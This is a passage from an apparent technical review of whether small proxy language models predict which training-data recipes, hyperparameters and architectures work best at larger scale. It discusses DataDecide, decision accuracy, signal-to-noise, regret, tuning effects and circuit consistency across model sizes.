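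At full scale, one matched pair of models, each trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, would cost $2.7 billion to $5.4 billion. A laboratory might conceivably pay that once, but sixteen runs per arm would cost $43 billion to $86 billion, which exceeds even the largest budgets. Newer chips would lower these figures, but not by enough to make repeated frontier runs routine. Rerunning the last 1% of a frontier model's training would cost $13 million to $27 million each time, which a laboratory could afford to repeat. However, only the company that trained the model has the checkpoint, optimizer state and training text needed for the rerun.

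## Whether small models predict which data is better at larger scale

Comparing twenty data recipes is practical with small models, but the results help a developer of larger models only if the recipes that win at the small size also win at the large one. Testing that requires training large models on the losing recipes too, which developers rarely do. They usually pick a recipe from small experiments, train one large model on it and find that the model is good. Magnusson and colleagues point out that this never shows whether a rejected recipe would have done better. They built DataDecide so that anyone could compare small-scale results with large-scale ones.

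### DataDecide and decision accuracy

The suite's 25 recipes start from well-known public corpora, including C4, Dolma, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline. Some are the corpora as published. Others leave out one kind of source, such as code or Reddit posts, apply a different quality filter, or mix two corpora in various proportions. The 14 model sizes range from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and a full run used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla recommendation. A published rule set the learning rate and batch size for each model size, without separate tuning for each recipe. (*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) argues that fixed settings can distort such rankings.)

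The 1-billion-parameter models are the targets and the smaller ones are the proxies. A recipe's target score is its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks over three seeds. Decision accuracy measures how often a proxy size picks the same winner as the target:

decision accuracy = pairs of recipes with the same winner at both sizes / all pairs of recipes

Suppose four recipes produce these made-up scores:

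| Recipe | Proxy score | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 52 |
| B | 34 | 51 |
| C | 31 | 49 |
| D | 32 | 44 |

Four recipes make six pairs. The proxy and target rankings both place A and B above C and D, which covers four pairs, but they order A and B differently, and also C and D. Decision accuracy is therefore 4/6, or 67%, where guessing would average 50%. It depends only on order, so misordering C and D, which are 5 points apart at the target size, lowers it by the same amount as misordering A and B, which are 1 point apart.

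Ranking the 25 recipes by the scores of the 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better recipe in about 80% of the 300 pairs, leaving about 60 wrong. Each small run used about 2% of the target model's compute. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used for the small models. A partly trained model predicted about as well as a smaller, fully trained one that had used the same compute, so a team gains little by requiring finished runs.

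The 80% figure also depends on which recipes are in the set. Some pairs compare very different corpora, while others compare two thresholds of the same filter. A small model should predict the better recipe easily for the first kind of pair, but be close to chance for the second. Matched pairs in counterfactual retraining often differ in only a percent or so of their text, so the 80% figure probably overstates how well a small model would predict the direction of such an effect.

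Other groups report similar agreement using different measures. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the prediction errors of 57-million-parameter models correlated highly with those of 760-million-parameter models across training corpora, though the larger models took 175 times as much compute. For mixtures of data sources, *Olmix* (2026) found a rank correlation of about 0.89 between proxy models with at least 15 million parameters and target models with 1 billion. The correlation fell to 0.73 for 1-million-parameter proxies, which the researchers considered too unreliable to guide a decision.

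### Why scaling laws did no better

A ranking at one size cannot anticipate a crossover, in which a recipe that starts behind improves faster and overtakes another. Scaling laws should in principle do better because they follow each recipe's trend. The standard version in DataDecide fits two curves per recipe:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

One curve predicts a model's loss on the benchmark, L, from its training compute, C. The loss falls towards a floor, E, as compute grows. A second, S-shaped curve converts that loss into accuracy. For each data recipe, a researcher fits both curves to results from small models of several sizes and extends them to the larger target model's compute. The researcher then picks the recipe with the highest predicted accuracy.

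Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none led to better decisions than ranking recipes at a single size with the same compute. The best version's predictions of the target models' accuracy were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the standard version's by 3.1. Errors of that size can easily reverse the order of two similar recipes, although an error that affected every recipe equally would not change the ranking.

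The researchers infer from the 80% figure that relatively few crossovers occur between the proxy and target sizes. But they also saw the recipes' trends cross frequently and found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise, so the result doesn't show that crossovers are rare. A better scaling law might still predict more accurately than the simple ranking.

### Signal and noise

How well the proxies predicted the better data varied widely between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute predicted it consistently. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, only unfinished checkpoints of the target models did noticeably better than guessing. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, predictions were not useful until the proxies reached a certain amount of compute, and then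 improved steadily.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tried to explain these differences with two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained on different recipes

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one model

Suppose 25 small models score from 36 to 46 on a benchmark, with a mean of 40. The signal is 10/40, or 0.25. If a typical model's last five checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise is 0.5/40, or 0.0125, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

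Neither quantity alone predicted decision accuracy well. HellaSwag scores, for example, vary little between checkpoints, but also vary little between recipes. Recipes differ more on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but a single 1-billion-parameter model's score spanned 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. The ratio correlated with decision accuracy at R = 0.79, accounting for about 63% of the variation, which makes it a useful guide to choosing a benchmark. The signal depends only on the best and worst models, so a single terrible recipe can raise it without making the others any easier to separate. The researchers chose this definition because it gave the highest correlation of more than 20 measures of spread.

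Noise between checkpoints can be measured from a single training run, whereas noise between seeds requires more runs. To test whether checkpoint noise could stand in for seed noise, the team trained twenty more 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also had more noise between seeds (R² = 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Researchers with one run per arm can therefore use its checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are noisy. However, the checkpoint figure may well understate the standard deviation between seeds, because late checkpoints of one run share a seed and nearly all their training.

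Heineman and colleagues then changed the benchmarks to improve the ratio. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and keeping only the 16 with the best ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and ten of those subjects were also among the 20 with the worst ratios. Averaging each model's score over its final checkpoints raised decision accuracy on a 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, but changed it by less than a point on most individual benchmarks.

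### Scores that suit small models

The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with a continuous score. A small model may get nearly every hard question wrong, so its accuracy gives almost no information about its training data, but the probability it assigns to the right answer can still change with the data. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer (in bits) divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table shows decision accuracy in percent for 150-million-parameter proxies and 1-billion-parameter targets.

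| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | School science | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| SQuAD | Finding answers in a passage | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 74.3 | 95.7 |
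| Minerva MATH | Mathematics problems | 51.0 | 90.0 |

Some of this improvement comes from an easier prediction task. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same score at both sizes, so the right-hand column appears to measure whether bits per byte in the proxy predicts bits per byte in the target, while a developer usually wants to know which model will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues kept accuracy as the target and changed only the proxy's score, to the average probability of the correct answer. Decision accuracy still exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks with 0.01% of the target's compute. On two mathematics benchmarks it stayed near chance, and passed 80% only when they scored the target by probability as well. The 90% for Minerva MATH probably also depends on using an easier score for the target.

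Continuous scores can also measure something other than ability. In DataDecide, the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, predicted which data would be better at the target scale about as well as the probability of the right answer did. DataDecide suggests that this total reflects whether a model has been trained on text about the subject. That is useful for choosing data, but a model can assign high probability to all four options without favoring the correct one. As the proxy models' compute approached the target's, accuracy tended to predict better than either probability score.

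*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) scored small models on how well they predicted a frontier model's written reasoning, which is longer than a benchmark's short answers. The score gave more weight to tokens the frontier model was confident about. With it, proxies below 100 million parameters reached 80.8% decision accuracy on the 25 recipes, averaged over two benchmarks. Earlier scores needed 100 to 700 times as much compute to match the new score's decision accuracy.

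Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, counted how often the next token of a stronger model's solution was among the small model's five most probable tokens, giving more weight to common tokens. With 4-million-parameter models and about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, this measure exceeded 85%. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed over a tenth of the target's compute to do as well. However, they picked the measure from a library of 80 after seeing how each performed on these recipes, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The whole line of work has a milder version of this problem, because every group has been improving its methods on the same 25 recipes.

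### What a wrong pick costs

A developer eventually trains on one recipe, so how much a bad proxy hurts depends on which recipe it ranks first, while decision accuracy depends on all the pairs. In the made-up example, the proxy ranks B first, and a developer who followed it would lose 1 point compared with A. A proxy that ranked the recipes C, A, B, D would also get four of six pairs right, but a developer who followed it would lose 3 points.

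Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, asks how large this loss, called regret, can be for a given level of agreement between the proxy and the target. The title refers to tornado forecasts from 1884 that were 96.6% correct, although forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

A proxy can have high decision accuracy and still recommend the worst recipe. Suppose it ranks K recipes correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only the K − 1 pairs that include this recipe are wrong, out of K(K − 1)/2, so the share of wrong pairs is 2/K. For DataDecide's 25 recipes, that is 24 wrong pairs out of 300. A proxy with a decision accuracy as high as 92% could therefore recommend the worst recipe, which would lose 7.6 points of average accuracy. None of the 13 smaller sizes exceeded 89%, so decision accuracy alone cannot rule out the worst choice for any of them.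 Adding recipes makes the problem worse, since with 100 recipes even a proxy with 98% decision accuracy could pick the worst one.

A high correlation between proxy and target scores does not guarantee a good choice of recipe either. Across all recipes and benchmarks, the scores of the 530-million-parameter models have a correlation of 0.977 with the target scores. But a proxy can raise this correlation by reflecting that some benchmarks are harder than others, which does not help in choosing a recipe. For a developer choosing a recipe for each benchmark separately, a proxy with that correlation could still lead to the worst choice every time, losing 12.1 points on average.

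These are limits on what the agreement figures can guarantee, and Viola warns against reading them as estimates. A real proxy is unlikely to order 24 recipes perfectly but put the worst one first. The audit also calculated the actual losses. A developer who chose the top-ranked recipe would have ended up within 1 point of the best for 4 of the 13 proxy sizes and more than 1 point below it for the other nine.

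That result is discouraging for a method that gets most pairs right, though the count is probably somewhat pessimistic. The audit treats the target scores as exact, but luck has likely inflated the highest of 25 noisy scores, which exaggerates the loss from choosing another recipe. The proxies also include the smallest models, and the latest released checkpoints of the 750-million-parameter models are only about 41% of the way through training.

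Decision accuracy still helps in choosing a proxy. When Viola calculated it within each benchmark, proxy sizes with higher decision accuracy generally lost fewer points (a rank correlation of 0.82). A measure that weights each mistake by the true gap between the recipes did slightly better, at 0.87. It also gave tighter guarantees, but even for the 530-million-parameter models, the guarantee allowed a loss of 5 points per benchmark.

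One remedy is to use the small models only to draw up a shortlist, then train the top few recipes at the target size. Viola analyzes this approach mainly for robot simulators, but it suits data recipes too. It requires several large runs instead of one, but can identify the best recipe even when the small models rank it near the top rather than first.

### Rankings that change with size

More seeds and better benchmarks would not correct every wrong pick, because the ranking of some recipes changes as models grow. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studied how many times to repeat a small body of text during training. With 35-million-parameter models and text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24. With 80-million-parameter models, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss by 0.139 nats, which means the model trained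 with 24 repetitions gave each held-out token about 15% more probability on average.

Such a reversal happens when the increase in size helps the trailing option more than the leader, by more than the leader's margin at the small size. The best number of repetitions plausibly depends on how readily a model memorizes, and larger models memorize more. A team should therefore be more cautious about using a small proxy to choose the number of repetitions than to choose a web filter.

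Nezhurina and colleagues found that the gaps between datasets widened as models grew, so their larger models are more informative than their smallest. They also suspect that MMLU scores at 1.7 billion parameters partly reflect how much instruction-like and reasoning text a corpus contains. If so, a corpus could score well on MMLU because of its format rather than its general quality.

Rankings on SQuAD may also change with scale. The 150-million-parameter models predicted the winner on only 62% of pairs. Noise at the target size cannot easily explain this, because SQuAD's signal-to-noise ratio among the 1-billion-parameter models is about 29 in bits per byte, nearly twice HellaSwag's. *Small-to-Large Generalization* also found that SQuAD was one of two tasks on which a class of proxy models failed to correlate highly with larger ones. Finding an answer in a passage may depend on an ability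 that the smallest models barely have, so the data that helps them may differ from the data that helps larger models.

### Larger targets and other outcomes

There is much less evidence for target models above 1 billion parameters. DataDecide's targets used about 50 times as much compute as its 150-million-parameter proxies. A leading 2026 model would use well over a million times as much compute as those targets, and nobody has published a comparable test across that larger gap.

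*DataComp-LM* (2024) went somewhat further. It tested ten ways of selecting data and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the target. The small models' scores had a correlation with the target's of 0.84 at 400 million parameters, 0.96 at 1 billion and 0.98 at 3 billion. These results are encouraging, but ten methods are few, and a correlation can be high even when the top two methods are in the wrong order.

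In their tests with 13- and 32-billion-parameter targets, Koh and colleagues varied the amount of training text but not its source. To test a change of data, they trained 1- and 7-billion-parameter models on one additional corpus, and further comparisons would have been too expensive. Their work also shows that small models can be poor predictors of larger models' reasoning performance. On a mathematics benchmark, their 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell slightly as training continued, while the larger models improved steadily. Patel and colleagues note that no suite like DataDecide exists for reasoning benchmarks, so their result on choosing data covers only simpler multiple-choice tests.

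All these studies test which recipe scores higher. The same recipe can score higher on both the proxy and the target for different reasons. A filter might help a small model by making its text more uniform and a larger one by adding facts, and decision accuracy would be the same as if one mechanism had operated at both sizes. Researchers who want to explain a behavior also need to know the size of an effect, which a ranking doesn't show.

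Benchmark scores also do not show whether dispositions, such as a tendency to associate nurses with women, transfer across scales. DataDecide's checkpoints are public, so a group could measure this association at every size and calculate its decision accuracy without training any models. This would show whether small models predict which recipe produces the stronger association, but not why, because the recipes differ in far more than their pronouns. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* has already measured social bias in the 1-billion-parameter DataDecide models.

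## Whether failed transfer comes from size or from tuning

A small experiment may favor the wrong data recipe or architecture because small models differ too much from large ones, or because the models were poorly tuned. Two groups of researchers mostly blame tuning. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that experiments mislead because researchers train every model in a comparison with the same hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues argue that small models are unusually hard to tune, so many experiments compare small models that are far from their best. If either group is right, a team with little money could get more trustworthy results by tuning better. But tuning each model separately changes the hyperparameters along with the factor being tested, and counterfactual retraining is supposed to change only one factor.

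### The same learning rate for every corpus

A company that adopts a data recipe will normally go on to tune its hyperparameters for that recipe. Wang and colleagues therefore think researchers should judge each recipe by the lowest loss it can reach:

best recipe = the recipe D with the smallest value of min_λ L(D, λ)

Here L is the loss on held-out text and λ stands for the hyperparameters. Most experiments, including DataDecide, compare recipes at a single setting λ₀ chosen in advance.

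A small change in learning rate can reverse which of two training corpora gives better results. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters on DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, and on a version with a stricter filter against repetitive documents. The ordinary filter drops a document if repeated five-word sequences make up more than 15% of its characters. The stricter filter lowers that threshold to 8%, with similar changes for longer sequences. At the lower of two similar learning rates, the ordinary corpus gave better validation loss and a better average on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better. Each result is an average over three seeds, and all the models were the same size, so size cannot explain the reversal. Wang and colleagues suspect that smaller updates work better on repetitive text, but this comparison does not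 test that.

They explain such reversals with a Taylor expansion of a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

−ηa + ½η²b, where a = ∇L_val · ∇L_train and b = ∇L_trainᵀ H ∇L_train

The first term is the benefit of the step. It is large when the direction that lowers the loss on the training text also lowers it on the validation text. The second term is a correction for curvature, which H, the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, describes. Because it grows with the square of the learning rate, it hardly matters for tiny steps but can dominate for longer ones. These made-up numbers show the effect:

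| | a | b | Change in loss at η = 0.01 | Change in loss at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 2 | 30 | −0.0185 | −0.05 |
| Corpus B | 1.5 | 10 | −0.0145 | −0.10 |

Corpus A gives the larger improvement at the low rate and corpus B at the high one. They tie at 0.05.

### A very small learning rate as a remedy

Tuning every arm takes many runs. As a shortcut, Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The first term then determines the ranking.

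The expansion explains why rankings flip, but it doesn't show that the ranking at a tiny learning rate is the right one. In the made-up example, the best step lowers the loss by 0.067 on corpus A and by 0.113 on corpus B, so corpus B would win after tuning even though corpus A wins at a tiny rate. Wang and colleagues prove that tiny rates give the right order in a much simpler kind of network, if it is wide enough, but the support for using them with language models is only experimental.

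The team built 23 data recipes and tuned larger models separately on each, using a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero). The project took more than 20,000 training runs. Recipe rankings from 125-million-parameter models trained at a tiny learning rate had a correlation above 0.95 with those from the tuned 1-billion-parameter models. At ordinary learning rates, the correlation between rankings from small models and those from a tuned 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75.

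The researchers also measured the quantity a directly and summed it over the first 2,000 steps. Even at higher learning rates, this sum correlated at about 0.88 with the ranking of the tuned larger models, while the correlation for the small models' own losses fell below 0.4. This supports their explanation, since the useful information was still present and something else in ordinary training obscured it.

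The 0.95 figure probably overstates somewhat how well the method works. It is for loss on held-out text from the Pile, and ten of the 23 recipes were mixtures of the Pile's own sources. Training at a tiny learning rate mostly measures how similar the training text is to the validation text, which is likely to be a good guide when so many recipes differ in how much of the Pile they contain. But tiny rates also improved predictions for nearly all the other measures, including benchmarks, so this similarity cannot fully explain the improvement.

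The shortcut is attractive for choosing data. Results at tiny learning rates varied less between seeds, and in a test with 70-million-parameter models, about 3,000 of the 11,000 training steps were enough for a correlation above 0.95. The shortcut is much less useful for explaining behavior. Wang and colleagues say that such rates are impractical for training a complete model because learning is so slow. A model that has learned very little may produce a correct ranking of corpora but have no stable association between nurses and women to study.

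### Hundreds of settings for a small model

Lourie and colleagues studied changes to the model instead of the data. They wanted to know whether the usual scaling law,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

holds for very small models. As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. Other researchers had reported that laws fitted to models below 100 million parameters were unreliable.

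The team trained more than 800 models at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. Each model had random values for seven hyperparameters, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They then fitted the law to the best results at these sizes and checked its predictions for models with up to 268 million parameters.

This worked better with more combinations per model size. With four, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. The choice of which parameters to count made little difference by comparison.

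Small models need so much searching because few combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of getting that close at the smaller size and 73% at the larger, and the smaller size needs 16 tries to reach 73%. Even 0.1 bits is a loose standard, because the team's best law typically predicted the loss of the 268-million-parameter model with an error of only about 0.004.

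This difference can look like an effect of size. Suppose a team tries four settings for each of two architectures. At 4 million parameters, one may win because it happened to get a good setting. At 134 million, luck matters less and the better architecture is more likely to win. The ranking would then change with size even if the same architecture was better at both sizes.

The exact numbers depend on how widely the researchers searched. Their learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, and nobody starting from a published recipe would try most of that range. An experienced team would probably need far fewer than 256 tries. The trend with size is more convincing because the researchers used the same search ranges for every size. Those ranges might still suit larger models better.

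### Testing the method on an old question

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the placement of normalization layers, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. The original transformer applied normalization after adding each layer's output to the running total (post-norm). Later designs applied it before each layer's calculation (pre-norm), and a theoretical analysis in 2020 explained why this makes training easier.

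The small experiments also favored pre-norm. It scaled better from 4 to 134 million parameters, and good settings were easier to find. Many post-norm runs still ended at the same poor level even at the largest size. The researchers had tried about four times as many settings for post-norm at the two smaller sizes. Extra tries can only improve the best result, so this makes pre-norm's win more convincing. However, they knew the accepted answer before they began, and an open question would be a harder test of the method.

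Their fitted curves gave conflicting predictions for much larger models. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm somewhere beyond the sizes tested if each architecture had its own floor, E, but pre-norm stayed ahead if the two shared one. The team chose pre-norm partly because it performed better at the sizes they tested and partly because it was easier to tune.

They warn against relying on long extrapolations for the same reason. They fitted the law several times to independent samples of runs at the same four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further away, where the prediction depends mostly on E, the loss floor. The small models' losses are still too far above E to determine its value.

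Poor tuning makes this worse. The paper's appendix gives a formula for how errors spread in the simpler case where E is known. If the 4-million-parameter model's loss above the floor is 1% too high because of poor tuning, the fitted line becomes too steep, and a prediction for 1 billion parameters based on the same four sizes is about 1.7% too low. An undertuned small model can therefore make an architecture seem to improve faster with size than it does.

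### When equal loss means equal ability

Comparing architectures by loss makes sense only if models with the same loss have similar abilities. The main evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which plotted the loss of more than 6,000 checkpoints on general text against their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Checkpoints trained on the same corpus fell close to a single curve. Changing the model's size, learning rate or weight decay did not move them off it, and changing the architecture moved them only slightly. Changing the corpus put them on a different curve.

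The table gives some of their results, which show both halves of this finding. It compares Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Each model has about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens, either from C4, a filtered web corpus, or from the parts of the Pile without copyright problems. All figures are losses, so lower is better.

| Model | Trained on | FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
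|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 |
| Mamba | Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 |

The four models are almost equally good at predicting FineWeb-Edu, a corpus none of them trained on. With the same training text, the two architectures also have similar benchmark losses, though they differ by 0.29 on MMLU after training on C4. The training corpus matters more than the architecture, with the C4 models doing better on everyday common sense (HellaSwag and PIQA) and worse on academic questions (MMLU). The loss on FineWeb-Edu alone does not predict this difference.

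Even removing near-copies from the Pile moved models to a slightly different curve. The rule may also have exceptions when the data stays the same. Some models that used the same embedding table for input and output tokens deviated from the curve, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relationship between loss and accuracy.

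Lourie and colleagues checked the rule on their own models and found that pre-norm and post-norm models with equal loss had similar accuracy on several benchmarks. But they limit their method to experiments that change the model and keep the data fixed. If the data changes, a lower loss may no longer mean greater ability. Benchmark scores don't follow scaling laws reliably enough to replace loss as the measure, so they conclude that small experiments on data currently have limited power to predict results at large scale.

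Most counterfactual retraining edits the training text, so tuning small models well doesn't show how the edit will affect larger ones. Swapping the pronouns near "nurse", for example, might reverse the word's gender association while leaving the overall loss almost unchanged. Even a team with perfectly tuned small models and an excellent scaling law for loss has to measure the association itself at every size.

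Wang and colleagues' results fill only part of this gap, because their strongest evidence is also about loss.

### Fixed settings or separately tuned arms

Wang and colleagues argue for separate tuning when choosing data. In an explanatory experiment, researchers usually want to know what the same training run would have produced from different text, so the natural control is to keep the original settings. If they retuned the settings for the edited corpus and the model's association between nurses and women weakened, the new learning rate might be responsible. Separate tuning shows what the best model on each corpus would be like, which may well be more useful to a developer deciding whether to adopt the edit.

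The best data mixture can change with the learning rate. Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on six mixtures of web text that resembled Wikipedia and web text that didn't, using a range of learning rates. At a rate of 0.003, the mixture with 70% Wikipedia-like text had the lowest loss. When each mixture was trained at its own best rate, the 50% mixture's loss was more than 0.05 lower than the 70% mixture's. The 70% mixture is still the better choice for anyone who has to train at 0.003.

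In this example, though, an ordinary learning rate would have avoided the problem. The mixture ranking was correct at rates below 0.001, and 0.003 is three times the highest rate in the team's grid for its larger models.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where leaving a setting fixed led earlier researchers to a misleading explanation. Those researchers had trained models on patterns from a simulated grid of cells before training them on ordinary text. They reported lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and thought the patterns had taught the models something useful for language. Stern and colleagues reproduced the gain with a 400-million-parameter model, then changed the spread of the random numbers that make up the initial embeddings from 1 to 0.02. The table shows perplexity relative to the original control, which is set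 to 100.

| | Original spread | Smaller spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 100 | 91 |
| Grid patterns first | 94.6 | About 91 |

The left-hand column is a valid matched comparison, and the patterns helped under those conditions. But reducing the initialization spread improved the control more than adding the patterns had, and with the smaller spread the two arms were indistinguishable. The patterns may have mainly made up for a poor starting point. Stern and colleagues call fixed settings "a natural design choice" for isolating the effect of the patterns, but recommend that future studies vary the initialization in both arms.

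They also found that tuning did not explain everything. In 336-million-parameter models with the best initialization for each arm, training on the patterns first still helped when 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text followed, but not when 1 billion did. Even a carefully tuned experiment on a child-sized corpus would therefore have found a real effect that disappears with more text.

In many comparisons, the same option comes out ahead when the settings change. This can happen even when a setting has a large effect on the results. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compared four vocabulary sizes at five learning rates. Larger vocabularies gave a lower loss at every rate, although the learning rate changed the loss by over ten times as much as vocabulary size did.

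A small edit to the text is also less likely to cause trouble if the shared settings already suit the original text well. Near the best learning rate, loss barely changes with learning rate, so retuning for a slightly different corpus can improve the loss only a little. This need not hold for other measurements, such as gender bias, which might rise or fall steeply around the learning rate that gives the lowest loss.

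Researchers who use the same settings for every model must also choose what those settings should be. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), some versions of a 40-layer model became unstable at the planned learning rate, so the researchers trained every version at a third of that rate. This was fair in that it treated all versions the same, but the original rate might have suited the stable versions better.

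Tuning each arm also requires choosing which text to measure the loss on. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the predicted best learning rate for a large language model depended strongly on this choice. A team studying pronouns would have to use ordinary text, edited text or some mixture for both arms, and different choices could favor different arms.

Short runs can reduce the work of tuning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer architectures, each with its own learning rates. The researchers tried eight rates at each of 11 small widths, using only 5% of the usual training text, and fitted a curve to estimate the best rate for larger models. The best rate for a short run may not be the best for a full one, but tuning each architecture this way is still better than assuming that a transformer and an older LSTM need the same rate.

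For most explanatory experiments, I would keep the settings fixed in the main comparison and then repeat it at a few others. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does this for a small artificial language. The researchers varied the learning rate, the number of layers and the batch size one at a time, with ten seeds for each setting, and the difference between their two training curricula kept the same direction. If a team can run only one extra setting, it would probably learn the most by training both arms at the learning rate that works best for the edited arm. The main comparison already uses a rate that suits the original text, so an effect that appears at both rates is unlikely to come from a setting that favored one arm.

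## Effects that change with size and the distance to frontier models

Lourie and colleagues found that small models are harder to tune, so better tuning would remove some of the differences between results from small and large models, but not all. Some effects look much the same at every size that researchers have tried, some grow or shrink with size, and some appear only above a certain size. Almost all the published evidence on this comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

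### Mechanisms that form at the same point in training

The best evidence for stability concerns simple skills. A circuit is a small part of a model that can perform a task almost as well as the whole model. To check a candidate circuit, researchers run the model on a normal sentence but replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from an altered sentence. If the model still gives the right answer, the circuit is enough for the task.

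Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The others are matching a pronoun to a name, matching a verb to its subject, and choosing a year later than a given one. Each circuit had to reach at least 80% of the full model's performance using at most 5% of the model's connections.

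The attention heads used for these tasks formed at similar points in training regardless of model size. Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, mostly appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000 of 143,000. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. The models learned the tasks at about the same time. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. On the task with John and Mary, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

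Tigges and colleagues also found that models of up to 2.8 billion parameters chose the right name by largely the same steps as the 160-million-parameter model, although the larger models also used a type of head that the smaller one lacked. Individual heads sometimes lost their role during training and others took over, but the overall method stayed the same. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. Claims about how a model solves one of these tasks therefore transferred better than claims about which parts it uses or how many.

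The tasks were chosen to be easy enough for small models, and every model except the smallest ended up about equally good at them. Harder tasks may allow several methods, and a large model could use one that a small model can't. All the models also came from Pythia, so the similar timing may partly reflect the training schedule they share.

Size does affect how quickly models learn harder tasks. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) trained six small models, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on tasks such as sorting and arithmetic. The smallest took 6,900 training steps to learn to multiply a one-digit number by a two-digit one, and the largest took 3,400.

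Billa also measured how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively use, with a quantity called RankMe:

RankMe = exp(−Σ σᵢ log σᵢ)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the model's activations on a set of test examples, scaled to sum to 1. If the activations spread evenly over k directions, RankMe equals k. RankMe put seven test sets, covering skills such as grammar, arithmetic and factual recall, in the same order in the 160- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models. The order was nearly the same at 2.8 billion parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.964, the value produced by swapping one neighboring pair.

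Part of this stability may come from the test sets, which range from 16 to 200 examples. If each example contributes one set of activations, the activations from a 16-example test span at most 16 dimensions, regardless of the model's size.

Models of different sizes can also show the same internal pattern but end up with different abilities. On a logical deduction task, RankMe fell to a similar low point at step 32 in the 410-million- and 2.8-billion-parameter models and recovered by about step 1,000. The larger model reached 50% accuracy by the end of training, while the smaller one peaked at 28% and fell back to 4%. Billa treats the early fall and recovery as a precursor of the larger model's success, which began to show about 49,000 steps later. But the smaller model went through the same fall and recovery, so a researcher could not have used the pattern to predict which model would learn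 the task.

### Effects that appear only in larger models

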